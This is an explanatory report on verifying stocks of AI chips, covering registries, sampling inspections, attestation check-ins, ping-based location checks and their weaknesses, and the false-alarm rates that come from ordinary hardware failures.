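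### From the packaging plant to the data centre

Companies that cut, package and test chips are less concentrated than the fabs. Shavit therefore proposes a secure chain of custody for wafers and dies, in which the most recent holder is responsible for anything that goes missing. The chain ends when the chip reaches its final owner and is recorded in a directory of owners.

Counting memory stacks provides a cross-check at the packaging stage. An 80-gigabyte H100 contains five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 420,000 of these chips need 2.1 million stacks. A packaging plant that hid 6,000 chips would have to explain where 30,000 stacks had gone, and a different company would hold the delivery records. The plant will also ruin some stacks by accident. A 1 per cent loss would be 21,000 stacks, enough for 4,200 chips, so damaged stacks need to be destroyed under supervision too.

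If the plant ships 420,000 chips a month and delivery takes ten days, about 140,000 are always in transit, and an owner who is missing a chip may claim that it is among them. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes digital waybills, which are harder to forge than paper ones, and a requirement that approved logistics companies report any shipment that doesn't arrive on time.

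Baker adds cameras and GPS devices on the vehicles, and a rule that sites must keep chips for a minimum period before sending them on. Without such a rule, a warehouse could always tell inspectors that it had just shipped the chips they wanted to see. The IAEA deals with the same excuse through "mailbox declarations", in which a plant reports its material as it arrives and must then keep it long enough for inspectors to visit.

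For the data-centre stage, *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) describes what a chip registry might contain. Anyone who exported or transferred AI chips would report the chips' serial numbers and models, the end user, and the building meant to house them. Sellers generally already have this information in their product-tracking software, and Grunewald and Aird expect the work to take about one full-time employee at each exporting company.

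Repairs are harder to predict. Technicians at the supercomputing centre replaced 0.45 per cent of its chips a year, but CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) roughly estimated a failure rate of 5 per cent for chips in intensive use, by multiplying the rate on Nvidia's specification sheet by about five. In a stock of a million chips, 4,500 would fail each year at the lower rate and 50,000 at the higher one. If a repair takes two months, the repair shops would hold about 750 or 8,300 chips at a time. An owner who reported 8,000 chips in repair might be telling the truth or hiding nearly all of them, and the verifier could find out only by visiting the shops and reading serial numbers.

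### Baker's layers of inspection

Baker lists the ways a state could obtain undeclared chips and proposes at least two checks on each. To detect under-reported production, Baker would put instruments on the chip-making machines or their power supplies, monitor the fab's purchases for undeclared materials, and watch its exits. Inspectors would also compare the building with its declared plans to look for a hidden production line.

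Watching the exits is an idea from arms control, where inspectors stayed outside missile factories and examined what came out. Scher and Thiergart think the fences and cameras data centres already have would probably be good enough for this if both sides could monitor them. Fabs look harder to monitor to that standard, because a die is about the size of a postage stamp, while a missile needs a railway wagon. The 6,000 dies in the example would come from 100 wafers, which fit in four of the boxes fabs use to carry wafers.

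In data centres, Baker's inspectors would pick serial numbers from the list and ask to see those chips, to find any that are missing. They would also pick chips from the racks and look for their numbers on the list, to find chips that should not be there. Meanwhile, some inspectors would stand at the exits so that nobody could move chips out of a room before the others reached it. Inspectors or unattended cameras would also watch chips being destroyed at the end of their lives.

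Baker counts at least five layers of defence against a large hidden stock and expects some to have a detection probability of at least 90 per cent. Five independent layers would together miss only 3 per cent of violations even if each detected only half, but several of Baker's layers would fail together. A false entry in the registry would mislead every inspector who used it, and a government that expelled the inspectors would disable most of the layers in a day. Interviews and tips from insiders, which Baker includes throughout, depend least on the official records. Baker offers the scheme as evidence that verification could work with familiar methods, not as a policy recommendation.

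### How many serial numbers to check

If *M* of *N* listed chips are missing, a randomly chosen serial number has a chance *M*/*N* of belonging to a missing chip. The chance that *s* independent checks all miss is (1 − *M*/*N*)<sup>*s*</sup>. For a detection probability *p*, this must equal 1 − *p*, which gives the sampling rule that Baker and CNAS both use:

*s* ≈ ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *M*/*N*)

A 90 per cent chance of detection requires about 2.3 × *N*/*M* checks. This number depends on the fraction of chips missing, so doubling the stock doubles the number of checks if the number of missing chips stays the same. The table applies the rule to a million listed chips. The last column shows how long a diversion would last on average if inspectors made 230 checks every 90 days.

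| Chips missing from 1,000,000 | Checks for a 90% chance of detection | Mean detection time with 230 checks every 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 230 | 55 days |
| 1,000 | 2,300 | 13 months |
| 100 | 23,000 | 11 years |
| 17 | 135,000 | 63 years |

The first row is encouraging if the concern is industrial-scale training. The last row shows the smallest violation of MIRI's rule, and random sampling is almost useless against it unless inspectors check more than a tenth of all the chips.

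Checking serial numbers still has a big advantage over looking around the site. Grunewald and Aird describe a smuggler who sets up a real cloud-computing company, buys about 8,000 chips a year, sends 80 per cent of them to China and rents out the rest. A visiting official would see a working data centre with real customers, and an export-enforcement expert told them that such a scheme could go unnoticed for years. But four in five of the serial numbers would belong to missing chips, so an official who asked to see three chips, picked at random by serial number, would expose the company 99 per cent of the time.

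Thieves also tend to take chips by the server or by the room, so it is worth counting the whole site. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Aarne and Grunewald propose that private auditors visit data centres, check that the number of servers is right and examine a few closely. About 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, provided that auditors visited larger sites more often. Checking one serial number at each of those 420 inspections would have only about a 1 in 2,400 chance of finding a particular missing chip, so nearly all the detection comes from counting everything at each site.

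Auditors need the closer examination as well because a count can't distinguish a working server from a replica. Labels and stickers are easy to move. An electronic serial number is harder to fake, but someone with enough skill and access to the chip might copy the secret key behind it. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, developed a way to recognise individual chips from their hardware characteristics, with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests. They intended it for remote location checks, but an inspector could use it to compare a chip with a fingerprint taken at the factory. The method would have to work across millions of chips that have aged and run hot for years.

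### Inspectors and money

Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could monitor the world's AI chips, slightly fewer than the IAEA's 280 active inspectors in 2021. These inspectors would search the chips' logs for evidence of a forbidden training run, rather than search for undeclared chips. Special firmware would occasionally save a record of the model in memory to those logs.

Shavit assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The aim is to give inspectors a 90 per cent chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end. To finish such a run in 30 days, a cheater would need about 1,290 chips running at full speed, or one in 7,800 of the total. Each chip saves a record once every ten days on average, so about 95 per cent of the chips involved would contain evidence by the end of the month. Under the sampling rule, inspectors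 would have to check about 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year. Shavit assumes one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year.

The arithmetic applies fairly well to missing chips. Looking for 1,290 absent chips among 10 million every 30 days would take about 218 inspectors, since they can detect an absent chip without a log. It would take about 480 if the stock is nearer the 22 million that Epoch AI's figures imply. But the assumption that each inspector checks 1,000 chips a year may be too cautious. It allows nearly two hours per chip, while CNAS expects its staff to need less than ten minutes. Some of the difference arises because Shavit's inspectors must also extract logs and look for subtle tampering.

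CNAS designed its programme for US export controls. Officials would check about 460 chips a year to have 90 per cent confidence that nobody had smuggled 10,000 of a million exported chips in any six-month period. Owners would post the selected chips to one of 30 US commercial offices, where staff would scan the serial numbers, look for tampering and return the chips within a day or two. The programme would cost about $10.9 million a year for 500 checks and only $11.8 million for 5,000, because most of the money goes on salaries and each extra check costs about $200.

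Having owners mail selected chips to inspectors works only if a diverted chip can't be retrieved in time. CNAS relies on the difficulty of sending one out of China or Russia before the deadline. Under an international treaty, the undeclared site might be an hour's drive from the declared one, so a cheater could fetch whichever chips the inspectors asked for. Inspectors would then have to visit the declared site with little warning. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, on-site inspections are effective but too expensive for routine use, and remote video tours would be cheaper. But an owner could stage a tour or use AI to generate the video.

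Even so, inspections look cheap next to the chips: Aarne and Grunewald estimate that auditors would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005 per cent of the purchase price. The number of visits may be a bigger obstacle. A stock of 22 million chips would need about 18,500 visits a year. The US export-control agency makes about 1,500 checks a year across all the goods it controls, and the IAEA carried out 2,900 field inspections in each of 2019 and 2020.

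Baker reached a similar conclusion about cost from much more pessimistic assumptions. With 2.5 billion AI chips in the world, inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 a year for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a serious violation. With 22 million chips, they would have to examine between 500 and 5,100 a year. Baker calculated that inspections would cost 0.006 per cent of world economic output if each check put 100 chips out of use for a day and AI chips produced all of that output. This is about three times Baker's estimate for nuclear inspections. The calculation excludes fabs, where costs could be much higher if inspectors had to stop production to measure it.

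The cost of checking rises steeply as diversions get smaller. Detecting a diversion of 17 chips among 22 million with 90 per cent probability would take about 3 million checks. At $200 each, one round would cost $600 million, more than the $450 million the Trump administration requested for the whole US export-control agency in 2027.

### How long a diversion lasts

Suppose inspections happen every *T* days and each has a probability *p* of detecting a diversion that has already occurred. A thief who strikes at a random moment waits *T*/2 days on average for the next inspection. Each inspection that misses the theft adds another *T* days. The average number of misses before the first success is (1 − *p*)/*p*, so

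mean detection time = *T*/2 + *T*(1 − *p*)/*p*

With inspections every 90 days and a 90 per cent chance of detection at each, a theft would go undetected for an average of 45 + 10 = 55 days. A thief who knew the timetable would steal just after an inspection, raising the average to 100 days. Baker recommends short-notice inspections at random times, which make it impossible to plan around a timetable and difficult to borrow chips to pass an inspection.

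Inspectors can detect losses sooner, without making more checks, by spreading the checks out. If they made the same 230 checks at a steady rate of two or three a day, they would detect the loss of 10,000 chips in a million after 39 days on average. CNAS would draw samples every two weeks, but with only about 460 checks a year, it would take 79 days on average to detect the same loss.

All these figures assume that the chips were on the list. Random checks, however frequent, would never detect the 6,000 dies that a fab hid by misstating its yield, because no data centre would have reported them. Inspectors would discover that theft only through the factory half of the ledger, when they next reconciled the die counts.

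### Mistakes in the records

A check can fail even when no chip is missing, because someone mistyped a serial number, moved a server to another room or forgot to report a repair. The sampling rule does not account for these cases. Grunewald and Aird warn that a registry could contain wrong or incomplete data, especially if nobody inspects the chips and companies have little reason to report carefully. They do not estimate how often this would happen, and no public audit of AI-chip records appears to have measured it.

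Errors in the records can cause false alarms. If no chips were missing but 1 per cent of the records were wrong, a sample of 230 would have a 90 per cent chance of containing at least one mismatch, the same chance as if 10,000 of the million chips were missing. With errors in 0.1 per cent of records the chance would be 21 per cent, and with errors in 0.01 per cent it would be about 2 per cent. Keeping the chance of a false alarm below 5 per cent would require fewer than one error in about 4,500 records, or fewer than one in about 450,000 for the 23,000 checks needed to find 100 missing chips.

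The verifier could allow for a known error rate by taking a larger sample. If 1 per cent of records are normally wrong, inspectors could check 1,300 chips and raise the alarm at 20 or more mismatches. Honest owners would average about 13 mismatches and set off a false alarm about 4 per cent of the time. If 10,000 chips were also missing, the average would rise to about 26, and the alarm would go off about 90 per cent of the time. Poor records would make the search nearly six times larger. They would also make theft easier to hide, since a country could remove thousands of chips in total if each owner lost slightly fewer than the tolerance allowed.

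It would usually be better to investigate each mismatch. A mistyped serial number tends to leave both a listed chip that nobody can find and an unlisted chip in the rack. A theft leaves only the first, unless the thief has put in a substitute. Scanners and check digits (extra digits calculated from the rest of the number) would keep most typing errors out of the registry. If owners could resolve 99 of every 100 honest mismatches by producing the right chip, an error rate of 1 per cent would fall to 0.01 per cent, low enough for a sample of 230.

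Errors may also come in batches. One misaligned spreadsheet column could give a whole rack the wrong numbers, which would look like the theft of a rack until someone went to see it. An inspector already in the building could check the rack in minutes, while an official who had asked for a single chip by post might begin an investigation.

Late paperwork produces larger discrepancies. If buyers were late in confirming 2 per cent of the 420,000 chips in the illustrative month, 8,400 would appear to be missing, more than could be hidden by misstating yield by one percentage point. Most would be accounted for when the receipts arrived. The verifier could avoid these false alarms by waiting 30 days before acting, but the search for any chips stolen in transit would then start a month later.

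A dishonest warehouse might try to hide a January theft indefinitely by using February's deliveries to replace the stolen chips. This could work if the verifier compared only totals. It fails if the verifier compares serial numbers, because the buyer in February would receive chips with the wrong numbers and January's chips would still be missing.

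## How does a chip check in, and what does a missed check-in show?

A thief can copy a serial number onto a replica, so a chip identifies itself at check-in by signing a message with the private key sealed inside it. Nvidia already sells chips that can do this, although it developed the feature to protect customers' data, not to track chips.

### One check-in, step by step

Each private key has a mathematically linked public key, and anyone who has the public key can check the chip's signature but can't produce one. A check-in based on Nvidia's present system would go like this:

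1. At manufacture, Nvidia fuses a private key into the chip. Software, firmware and the host computer never see the key, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. Every H100 has a different one, and Nvidia issues a certificate for the matching public key (Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100*).
2. The verifier sends a *nonce*, a random number that it has never used before. The reply must include the nonce, so an owner can't record one good reply and send it again every week.
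3. The chip takes measurements of its firmware, which work like fingerprints of the code, and signs a report containing them and the nonce.
4. The verifier checks that Nvidia issued the certificate and hasn't revoked it, and that the signature matches.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values for approved firmware.
6. The verifier logs the result. Nvidia's own service returns a signed token containing the nonce and an overall pass or fail (Nvidia's *GPU Claims*). Nvidia also collects the chip's unique identity and its IP address.

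At present, a chip typically attests only when a protected job starts, so one that runs the same job for a year may attest just once in that time. Software on the owner's side gathers the evidence and sends it to Nvidia (Nvidia, *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*). The chip's confidential-computing mode also needs a processor with similar security features beside it (*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025)). A check-in regime would have to add a timetable and a server that detects when a chip is late.

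Attestation also does not show where the chip is. Nvidia describes it as proof that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic firmware. The IP address is a clue, but an owner can easily route messages through another country. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes adding evidence from a second security module, certified by the cloud provider, to tie a job to a known data centre. That would help a customer who trusts the provider, but a treaty verifier might be checking the provider itself.

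### Measuring distance with a ping

Ping-based location verification limits how far a chip can be from a *landmark*, a trusted server in a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a landmark sends a challenge and the signed reply arrives 10 milliseconds later, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km. In general,

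maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

Any time the chip spends preparing its reply makes it seem farther from the landmark than it is. Without a signature, the timing would not show where the chip is, because another machine near the landmark could reply instead.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives an example based on real ping times between data centres. A signal from Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds to reach a landmark in Osaka, so a chip that replied this fast would be within 933 km of the landmark and almost certainly not in China. A signal from Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 km. This is much more than the actual distance of about 1,400 km because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. A chip in Tokyo with a bad connection could reply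 just as slowly, so a slow reply would justify further questions but wouldn't show that the chip was in China.

A round trip of 200 milliseconds or more doesn't rule out any location, because no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is nine times as far away.

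Radio and laser links can be faster than fibre, so a verifier worried about them could use the speed of light in a vacuum instead, which no technology could exceed. A ten-millisecond round trip would then show that the chip is within 1,500 km. But after some experiments with real ping times, IAPS expects that nearby chips would often fail this stricter test, perhaps more than half the time.

### Accuracy and coverage

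Several landmarks can locate a chip more precisely than one, because the chip must be inside every landmark's circle. An unsigned design note with the same title as the IAPS paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests that each landmark ping the chip about 20 times and use the fastest reply, since congestion can only add delay. The landmarks would also ping one another to measure how delay relates to distance on real routes. These measurements would give a maximum distance for each delay that holds about 95 per cent of the time.

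This gives smaller circles than using the speed of light, but it introduces some errors. If each of ten landmarks had an independent 5 per cent chance of producing a circle that was too small, about 40 per cent of chips at their declared locations would fall outside at least one circle. The design note proposes flagging a chip only after a pattern of suspicious readings over hours or days. Repeating the measurements deals with temporary congestion, but an unusually direct cable could give the same misleading result every time.

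The design note cites tests that located ordinary network nodes to within about 100 km, using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. For AI chips, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A simple version of this location check has worked on H100s, with Google's cloud servers as landmarks (Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*).

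Estimates of the number of landmarks needed worldwide have risen. Brass and Aarne thought several dozen would be enough to show that chips were outside restricted countries, with more of them near borders. Transformer quotes a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500, at about $25,000 a year each. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) also gives fewer than 500 as the number needed for good accuracy worldwide.

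An accuracy of 32 km is good enough for many export-control cases but poor for finding undeclared sites. An owner could move a thousand chips from a declared data centre to a warehouse 10 km away, reconnect them and keep passing the test. Under consolidation, an inspector would still have to visit the declared site to discover that the chips were gone.

### Cheating the stopwatch

An owner can delay replies on purpose, which enlarges the circle until it covers both permitted and forbidden places. IAPS suggests not accepting any reply slower than a set time as proof that the chip is where it should be. Delaying the replies to some landmarks more than others is harder to counter. IAPS cites a 2010 study in which added delays moved the apparent location by up to 1,000 km with a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection.

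An owner could also speed replies up by leasing *dark fibre*, unused cable that avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet. IAPS estimates that a line from Kaliningrad in Russia to Gdansk in Poland, about 100 km away, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. Signals in dark fibre still travel at 200 km per millisecond, so a circle calculated from that speed will still contain the chip. But the chip could fall outside the smaller circles based on landmarks' past measurements of ordinary routes.

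Hackers could attack the landmarks. In another study IAPS cites, an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift an estimated location by about 700 km. Landmarks inside a restricted country would give the best evidence that a chip was there, but they would also be the easiest for that country's government to tamper with.

### What each alarm means

A check-in can go wrong in four ways that might point to a diversion, and each has innocent explanations.

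| Alarm | What it establishes | What it leaves open | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | No valid reply has arrived since a known date | Where the chip is and whether anyone is using it | Power cut, new firewall, repair |
| Reply inconsistent with the permitted region | If fast, the chip is near a landmark elsewhere; if slow, its location is unconfirmed | Who moved the chip, if anyone did | Rerouted traffic, unreported sale |
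| One identity in two places | More than one machine can sign as this chip | Which machine is the original | Key issued twice by mistake |
| Altered firmware | The chip is not running an approved version | Whether the chip has moved | Late or failed update |

A sensible thief would let a chip miss its check-ins, because unplugging the network cable is easier than faking a location. A missed check-in is also the least informative alarm, because a chip can compute without contacting the verifier's server. The chip could be in a drawer, in its usual rack behind a misconfigured firewall, or training a model in a secret data centre. Investigators would know only the date and approximate place of its last valid reply.

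Check-ins can also fail on the verifier's side. For example, Intel's attestation service passes evidence about Nvidia chips to Nvidia for checking. If Nvidia's service is down, Intel's returns no token, and a long delay may cause the nonce to expire. The verifier would need to rule out such failures before blaming an owner. How strongly a missed check-in suggests wrongdoing also depends on how often compliant owners' chips miss check-ins.

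For a location alarm, a fast reply is much better evidence than a slow one. A chip that answers a landmark in Shanghai within 2 milliseconds is within 200 km of it, if nobody has tampered with the landmark. If a chip registered in Tokyo starts answering the Osaka landmark more slowly, the chip may have moved, or its data centre may have changed internet provider.

The alarm that is hardest to explain innocently is the same chip identity appearing in two places. Suppose a chip using that identity responds to a landmark server in Frankfurt and, an hour later, to one in Singapore, each time within 2 milliseconds. No chip could travel that far in an hour, so someone has probably copied the private key. Nvidia did not design its system to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip, and Tee and Happel suggest that ion beams or laser microscopes might extract the key.

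A careful thief would avoid this alarm, though, by leaving a decoy with the copied key at the declared site and never connecting the real chip to the internet. The decoy could sign whatever firmware report the verifier expected, so none of the four alarms would go off.

Tee and Happel's hardware fingerprints are meant to catch decoys, because a decoy would have to imitate the real chip's physical quirks. But each fingerprint took about 2.9 seconds to compute in their tests on 24 H200 chips. A 1 per cent variation in computing time, or 29 milliseconds, would change the chip's maximum possible distance by 2,900 km. A thief who sped up the calculation could also use the time saved to hide a chip that was further away.

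Nvidia's software has separate error codes for a wrong nonce, an invalid signature, a failed certificate check and mismatched firmware (Nvidia). The first three mean the verifier can't trust the message and may have learned nothing about the chip. Mismatched firmware in a properly signed report is more serious, since the chip may rely on that firmware to check in. An owner might also reinstall an older, genuine version with a known flaw. H100s have some protection against this, but Scher and Thiergart think it is probably not secure enough.

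The alarms are therefore useful mainly as leads. CSET considers pings the most practical way to check locations remotely, but its *Tracking AI Chips* recommends following them up with physical inspections and warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

### A chip that nobody enrolled

A server can detect a late check-in only if it has a record that the chip is due to check in. The verifier therefore needs a complete list of the chip identities issued at the factory, each with an owner and an intended location. CSET proposes making one organisation responsible for knowing where every chip should be, even after several sales. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says such a registry is more practical for AI chips than for most goods because so few factories make them.

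Nvidia's certificate records would be a good start, since they should include every H100 that can attest. But a chip can do computations without a certificate. Take the fab in the earlier example, which declared 420,000 good dies in a month and secretly sold another 6,000. If a packaging plant turned the hidden dies into working chips without enrolling them, all 420,000 declared chips could check in and the verifier would see no problem. To find the other 6,000, the verifier would have to compare the enrolment list with the count of dies. Check-ins therefore depend on the factory half of production reconciliation.

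The list must also cover chips that have never been switched on. If the verifier expects messages from a chip only after its first check-in, someone can steal the chip on its way to the customer without causing an alarm. Each new chip therefore needs a deadline for its first check-in. As in production reconciliation, the verifier should remove a scrapped chip from the list only after seeing it destroyed.

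### From diversion to alarm

For enrolled chips, the time until a silence alarm depends on two choices. One is the check-in interval, *I*. The other is the grace period, *G*, which is how long the verifier waits after a missed check-in before treating the chip as missing. A thief who unplugs a chip just before its next check-in has only the grace period before the alarm. One who unplugs it just after a check-in has the whole interval as well. For a theft at a random moment,

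mean detection time = *I*/2 + *G*

The table gives some examples. The last column shows how many stolen H100s would be needed to finish a banned training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP within the longest detection time, if they ran at the speed assumed in MIRI's draft treaty and moving them took no time.

| Check-in interval | Grace period | Mean detection time | Longest detection time | H100s that could finish a banned run first |
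|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 1.5 days | 2 days | 5,800 |
| 1 day | 14 days | 14.5 days | 15 days | 770 |
| 7 days | 14 days | 17.5 days | 21 days | 550 |
| 30 days | 30 days | 45 days | 60 days | 190 |

Stolen chips that stop checking in raise alarms when the grace period ends, whether there are 17 of them or 10,000. Random inspections could take decades to find as few as 17. However, 17 alarms may be hard to pick out from many others with innocent causes.

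Modern servers could easily handle daily check-ins from 22 million chips, which would average about 250 messages a second. But with a 14-day grace period, changing from weekly to daily check-ins reduces the mean detection time by only three days. Shortening the grace period would help more, though it would also cause more false alarms. Neither IAPS nor the design note proposes a grace period.

With a 30-day check-in interval, an owner could take chips to a hidden site for four weeks and bring them back in time to report. Daily check-ins would make this impractical, unless the hidden site was too close to the declared one for a ping to distinguish them.

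Theft in transit takes longer to detect. If customers had 60 days to install a new chip and the grace period was 14 days, a chip stolen as it left the factory would not trigger an alarm for 74 days.

### Licences that expire

In the system described so far, a missing chip keeps working after the alarm. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) contrasts this kind of reporting with chips that restrict their own operation in a forbidden place. A verifier could go further and require every chip to have an operating licence. After each successful check-in, the verifier would send the chip a signed licence valid for, say, 30 days. A chip without a valid licence would stop working or slow down.

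A chip that stopped checking in would then stop working, even if nobody knew where it was. A thief who stole chips just after a renewal could use them for up to 30 days. That is long enough for about 390 H100s to finish a banned run, but a smaller group's licences would expire first. After that, the thief could use the chips only by forging a licence or defeating the lock.

Licensing relies much more on the chip's own security than passive reporting does. Under passive reporting, a thief can disconnect the chip, but the verifier then knows that it has stopped checking in. Under licensing, the thief has to break into the chip, perhaps by interfering with its clock so that the licence never seems to expire. IAPS notes that a chip enforcing its own location rule could need a reliable internal clock. The design note proposes disabling or slowing chips only after thorough testing, and says this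 might require new tamper-resistant hardware.

Scher and Thiergart point out that a sufficiently secure processor attached to each chip would make location checks unnecessary. The verifier could then enforce rules on the chip remotely, wherever it was.

Mistakes would also harm honest owners more under licences than under passive reporting. A broken connection leads to a phone call or a visit under passive reporting, but under licences it could stop a hospital's computers. If the verifier's servers failed for longer than the permits lasted, every licensed chip in the world could stop. A government that controlled renewals could also use them to threaten other countries. The proposed US Chip Security Act rules out any reading that would require a kill switch or geofencing (CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*).

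IAPS mentions a milder penalty, slowing a chip's connections to other chips until its owner explains the problem. Large training runs need fast connections, so this would hamper a secret cluster while leaving each chip usable for smaller jobs. The verifier could also make permits last longer than the grace period. With daily check-ins, a 14-day grace period and a 30-day permit, an owner would hear from the verifier about two weeks before the chip stopped working, which should be enough time to repair a cable.

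## How often do chips that have not been diverted fall silent?

No published study appears to measure how often chips would miss a scheduled check-in for innocent reasons. The closest evidence comes from companies that train AI models on thousands of chips at once. One faulty chip can stop a whole training job, so operators log every interruption. These logs are an imperfect measure of missed check-ins, because a software bug can end a job while every chip stays connected, and a chip can lose contact with the verifier's server while its job continues.

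### Crashes and reboots

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 chips that was interrupted 2.3 times a day for every 1,000 servers. Hardware caused 78 per cent of the interruptions, most often through faulty memory. Maintenance on the host computers, system reboots, and broken network switches or cables each caused 5 or 6 per cent.

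At that rate, a fleet of a million chips in eight-chip servers would have nearly 290 interruptions a day. If each one silenced all eight chips, about 2,300 chips would drop out daily, but many would soon be back. *Leto* (2026) quotes figures from 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, where operators resolved 22.7 per cent of failures by restarting on the same hardware. When the AI company Reflection trained its Beam model on 6,144 chips, the job was interrupted 103 times in about three weeks and recovered each time, typically within ten minutes (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). However, a job often recovers by moving to a spare server, so the faulty server may stay offline for much longer.

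*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a smaller study by the software company Lablup, comes closer to counting how often chips fall silent. It recorded 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 chips, and in two of them a server became unreachable. Scaled up to a million chips, that would be about 580 silent chips a day, but two events are too few to give a reliable rate. Lablup also cites Meta's Llama 3 training run, reported in 2024, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s, or about 3.8 a day per 1,000 servers, so Meta's newer job was noticeably more reliable.

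Firmware faults can last longer. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of records from Delta, a supercomputer at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications. A small processor that manages the rest of the chip failed about once every 82 days in each server. This usually left the chip inoperable until someone reset it or rebooted the server, so the chip probably couldn't have answered a check-in. One such incident took 23 hours to resolve.

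Delta's servers were still available 99.5 per cent of the time, and the average fault took 0.3 hours to service. But a server could take up to 48 hours to finish its other jobs, undergo maintenance and reboot. During testing in 2022, one memory fault continued for 17 days because nobody was monitoring the chip closely enough to reset it. If the fault had also stopped the chip from signing messages, the chip would have been silent for longer than a 14-day grace period.

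### Repairs and spares

One broken part can make eight working chips fall silent. Wen, Markowitz and colleagues (2026) explain in *HardwareDx* that when a component fails at Google, the whole machine stops working. Monitoring software takes the machine offline, tests it for many hours and recommends a repair. The machine then waits for a technician, usually for even longer, and is tested again. If it still fails, the process starts over.

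Good automation greatly shortens this downtime. On a cluster of about 2,000 chips in Microsoft's Azure cloud, the average time to return a faulty server to use fell from 55.5 hours in March 2025 to about 5 hours in July, according to *SIGMA* (2025). Over the same months, the share of chips available for work rose from 86 to about 98 per cent. The repair times assume that replacement hardware is immediately available, however, and the chip maker's servicing schedule was the main bottleneck. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM has seen hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month, and many of those failures needed repair by the vendor. A chip sent back to its manufacturer can't check in while it is away, even if the server it came from is working.

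Spare servers could generally check in like any others, because operators tend to keep emergency spares switched on so that they can take over quickly. Lablup's cluster kept three of its 63 servers as spares, and Azure users held back about 5 per cent of their capacity. Individual spare chips and boards kept in a storeroom would stay silent.

### Power cuts, networks and bankruptcies

Some events silence thousands of chips at once. Delta had eight system-wide outages in 855 days, or about one every 107 days. Network problems caused three, the file system caused two, maintenance caused two, and a tornado that disturbed the power supply caused one. Not all of these would have stopped check-ins, because Cui and colleagues also count severe slowdowns that required a restart as outages. Reflection had several power failures that made its entire fleet unusable.

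Individual network links fail less often. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) quotes figures from Alibaba, where 0.057 per cent of the links between servers and rack switches failed each month, and 0.051 per cent of the switches had a critical error or crashed. With one link per chip, a million chips would lose about 19 links a day. Check-ins might not use those links, since data centres often have a separate network for management traffic. But check-ins would depend on other things that can break, such as an internet connection, a firewall rule or a digital certificate. Reflection, for example, lost a training job when its software's login credentials expired.

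Nobody seems to have published rates for the remaining causes. A military laboratory might keep its chips on a network with no outside connection, where they would be silent from their first day. Staff could carry challenges in and signed replies out by hand, but the delay would make the replies useless for measuring distance. A bankrupt cloud company might stop paying for electricity, silencing every chip at its site at once, with nobody left to answer the verifier's questions. Old chips also fall silent permanently when their owners scrap them.

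### From silences to alarms

For any one cause of silence, the expected number of false alarms is

alarms per day = *N* × *r* × *P*(*D* > *G*)

where *N* is the number of chips, *r* is the number of times a chip falls silent per day from that cause, *D* is how long the silence lasts and *G* is the grace period. The total is the sum over all the causes. A frequent fault causes few alarms if operators fix it within hours, while a rare one that kills the chip always causes an alarm.

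If 5 per cent of a fleet of a million chips fail for good or are retired each year, 50,000 chips fall silent, or about 137 a day. If thieves also divert 10,000 chips a year and leave them disconnected, another 27 fall silent each day. Before checking any repair or disposal records, the verifier would therefore expect roughly one in six of the permanently silent chips to have been diverted.

The share of silent chips that have been diverted depends heavily on the 5 per cent failure rate. At the supercomputing centre's replacement rate of 0.45 per cent a year, 12 chips a day would fail permanently, and more than two-thirds of the silent chips would have been diverted. Chips in an older supercomputer, Titan, lasted about 2.8 years on average, which *GATE* (2025) converts into a failure rate of about 30 per cent a year. At that rate, 822 chips would fail each day, and one silent chip in 31 would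 have been diverted.

Published failure rates can also count different kinds of hardware. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports a device failure rate of 6.25 per cent a year for a cluster of 128 second-hand AI chips, but only one of the eight devices that failed was an AI chip. Five were ordinary processors and two were network cards. Counting only the AI chip gives a rate of 0.8 per cent a year, compared with the 5 per cent assumed here. Retirement could matter more than failure in the long run. If owners kept chips for six years and the fleet stopped growing, they would retire about 17 per cent of them every year.

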